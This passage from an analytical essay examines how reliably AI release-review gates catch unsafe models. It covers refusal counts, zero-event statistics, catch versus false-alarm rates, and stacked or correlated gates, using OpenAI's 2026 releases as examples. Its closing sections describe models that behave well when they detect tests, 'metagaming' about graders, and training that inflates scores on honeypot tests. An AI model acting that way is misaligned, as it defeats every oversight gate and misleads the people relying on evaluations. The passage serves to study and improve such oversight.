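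This range does not cover the second half of 2026. At least five more model releases were reversed, or probably reversed, between June and September, which is more than in the previous eight years by the same count. Dividing those cases by a list that ends in May would exaggerate the rate, because the list omits the many models that the companies released after May and nobody stopped.

OpenAI's autumn releases show how much the answer depends on that list. The company released GPT-6 Astra in September and then GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Gangwar. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) notes that GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra followed, and in November Rojas reported the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which makes one cancellation in eight proposed releases. If GPT-6 Astra's probable delay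 counts as a reversal, OpenAI reversed one in four of all the proposed releases and two of the three Astra releases.

None of these fractions is a good forecast. One cancellation in eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3 to 53 per cent. The choice of period also biases the result, since nobody would have picked these eleven weeks if OpenAI had cancelled nothing.

Secrecy, by contrast, makes the count of reversals too low. The public learned of the committee's two delays only through a lawsuit, and of GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation through a newspaper. If outsiders hear of only half of all reversals, the range of 1 to 5 per cent becomes 2 to 10 per cent. Anticipated reactions are harder to correct for, because they leave no reversal to disclose.

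### What 20 approvals in a row can show

Suppose a committee's minutes record 20 reviews and no refusals. If the committee refuses a share *r* of the models it sees, the chance of 20 approvals in a row is (1 − *r*)^20, which falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 14 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, then, the minutes are compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 14 per cent.

Surgeons face the same problem when they report that an operation has had no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend using 3/*n* as the upper limit after *n* cases without an event. They give this rule for more than 30 cases, and for 20 its result is slightly high, at 15 per cent. By this rule, a committee would need about 100 approvals in a row to bring the limit down to 3 per cent, and about 300 to reach 1 per cent.

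The rule of three gives an upper limit, not a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule is pessimistic, and that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. Multiplying the limits for a staff panel and a board committee would therefore give a figure much less likely than "95 per cent confidence" implies. If a single guess is needed, 3.4 per cent is fairer, because a committee that refused models at that rate would have an even chance of approving 20 in a row.

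The calculation assumes that the refusal rate stays the same, that the minutes are complete, and that each review is independent of the others. Twenty updates to one model would provide much less evidence than 20 new models, because a committee that was satisfied with the first version would probably be satisfied with the rest.

A lack of publicly known refusals is weaker evidence than complete minutes that record none. If each refusal had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, a committee that initially refused all 20 models would still have a 12 per cent chance of appearing to have refused none. The lack of public refusals therefore could not rule out any refusal rate at 95 per cent confidence.

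### Why a refusal rate is not a catch rate

Even a complete record of refusals would not show whether the committee had refused the right models. The table of AI cases contains 12 reversals and seven reviews that failed or may have failed. The reversals make up 63 per cent of these 19 cases, but that percentage is not a catch rate, because nobody has shown that all 12 reversed releases were unsafe or that all seven of the others were. Two of the reversals, for example, were about Europeans' personal data.

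Suppose that 5 per cent of proposed releases are unsafe, and that a gate stops 60 per cent of the unsafe ones and 5 per cent of the rest. All three figures are invented, because no company has published the data needed to estimate them. Out of 10,000 proposals, 500 would be unsafe, and the gate would stop 300 of those along with 475 of the 9,500 acceptable ones. It would approve the other 9,225, of which 200, or about 2.2 per cent, would be unsafe.

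This gate refuses 7.75 per cent of proposals. Very different gates could refuse exactly as many.

| How the gate chooses its 775 refusals | Unsafe models stopped, of 500 | Acceptable models stopped, of 9,500 | Unsafe share of approved models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It catches every unsafe model | 500 | 275 | 0% |
| As in the example | 300 | 475 | 2.2% |
| At random | 39 | 736 | 5.0% |
| It refuses only acceptable models | 0 | 775 | 5.4% |

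An outsider who knew only the refusal rate could not tell these gates apart. The gate that refuses at random looks as strict as the others, but the models it approves are, on average, as dangerous as those proposed.

A rising refusal rate is no easier to interpret. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the company has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. If a company raises its bar without improving its tests, it will usually stop more unsafe models but also more acceptable ones. It would also refuse more often if its models became more dangerous and the bar stayed the same. Either change could explain why reversals became more common in 2026.

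Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general result. It works most simply with odds, meaning the number of unsafe models for each acceptable one:

odds after approval = odds before review × (1 − catch rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

With the invented figures, approval multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by 0.4 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.42, which cuts them by a little over half whatever the starting point. If 1 per cent of proposals were unsafe, 0.4 per cent of approved models would be, and if 20 per cent were unsafe, 9.5 per cent of approved models would be. The same committee's approval therefore offers less assurance about a model from a riskier batch. If models were becoming harder to control, a committee that never changed its methods would give weaker assurance each year.

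### Adding a second gate

Most companies have more than one gate, and how the gates are connected affects the result as much as the skill of each reviewer. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how an organisation's structure combines the errors of reviewers, who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, while in a polyarchy any one of several units can approve it, even if another has rejected it. With equally skilled reviewers, a hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also rejects more good ones.

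Suppose a company adds a second gate with the same invented catch and false-alarm rates, and requires both gates to approve a launch. Of the models that passed the first gate, the second stops 120 of the 200 unsafe ones and 451 of the 9,025 acceptable ones. About 0.9 per cent of the models that pass both gates are unsafe, compared with 2.2 per cent after one gate.

That result requires the gates' errors to be independent, meaning that when the first gate has missed an unsafe model, the second is no more likely to miss it than it is to miss any other unsafe model. The two gates will still often agree, because both respond to real danger. If the second gate repeats every error of the first, it stops nothing that the first let through, and the unsafe share stays at 2.2 per cent.

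The table applies the same invented figures to several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Unsafe share of approved models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| One gate | 60% | 5% | 2.2% |
| Two independent gates, both must approve | 84% | 9.8% | 0.9% |
| Two gates, the second repeats the first's errors | 60% | 5% | 2.2% |
| Two independent gates, either can approve | 36% | 0.3% | 3.3% |
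| Three independent reviewers, majority decides | 65% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

A company can have a polyarchy without intending to. In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft could each release GPT-4 to users, and Microsoft did so without the joint panel's approval. Two careful companies with that power would release more unsafe models than one, because a mistake by either is enough. Resubmission can have the same effect. If a team resubmits a rejected model unchanged and gets a fresh verdict, an unsafe model has two chances to pass, and the catch rate falls from 60 to 36 per cent. The catch rate may be little better if the team trains the model just enough to pass the test it failed.

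More gates are not always worth having. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, weigh the two kinds of error against each other and against the cost of more evaluation to work out the best size for an organisation and the best level of consensus for a committee. In the example, the first gate stops 1.6 acceptable models for each unsafe one. The second stops 3.8 for each further unsafe model, and a third independent gate would stop 8.9. Those extra false alarms are well worth accepting if an unsafe release could kill thousands of people, but hard to justify if it would mostly annoy users. The majority vote of three makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, but lets through about twice the share of unsafe models that two gates would if both had to approve.

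A company's refusal record could in principle show whether its second gate adds anything. An independent second gate in the example would refuse about 6 per cent of the models that reach it, while a gate that copied the first would refuse none. But the independent gate would have a 28 per cent chance of approving 20 models in a row. Reviewers would need to see 47 straight approvals to conclude, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, that the second gate was not working as the example assumes. Few board committees are likely to have reviewed that many major models.

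### When every gate relies on the same tests

Gates inside one company are unlikely to be independent. At OpenAI, the staff reviewers, the executives and the board committee all depend largely on the company's own tests. If those tests miss a fault, all three can reason correctly and still approve the model.

Suppose that a fifth of unsafe models have faults that the company's tests do not detect, and that each gate catches three-quarters of the others. Each gate's overall catch rate is still 60 per cent, as before. But two gates now catch 75 per cent of unsafe models instead of 84, even if the people at the two gates never influence one another, and about 1.4 per cent of approved models are unsafe instead of 0.9. A third gate would lower that share only to about 1.3 per cent. A fourth would raise it very slightly, because it would stop hundreds more acceptable models and almost no unsafe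 ones. Beyond that point, spending money on better tests would protect the public more than spending it on another committee.

A model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test makes the problem worse, because every gate that relies on such tests will make the same mistake. Running more tests of the same kind does not help. By the rule of three, 300 tests without a failure suggest a failure rate below 1 per cent, but if the model recognised them as tests, that limit applies only to situations it also takes for tests, not to ordinary use. The models best at spotting tests may also be the most capable, in which case the catch rate would be lowest where a mistake could do the most harm.

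OpenAI corrected its account of GPT-6 Astra's tests to caution that an absence of observed failures does not prove reliability. It also clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training, and how training related to its "honeypot" test, which tempts a model to misbehave. These details matter because training on something close to a test can improve the score without improving behaviour elsewhere, and every reviewer who trusted that score would then make the same error. OpenAI separately revised a section on "metagaming", in which the model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it.

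Nobody knows how often any real pair of gates misses the same faults. An outside examiner could estimate this by planting faults in test versions of a model and recording which ones each gate found. If the second gate caught about 60 per cent of the faults that the first had missed, the assumption in the example would be reasonable. If it caught hardly any, it would add little protection.

A second gate becomes more independent when it has its own evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. The pilot's rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication address the risk that assessors will go easy on the company, but an honest assessor can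 still repeat the company's mistakes. The assessors will add the most if they design their own tests or examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. If they mainly rerun the company's tests, a model that can recognise those tests will pass again.
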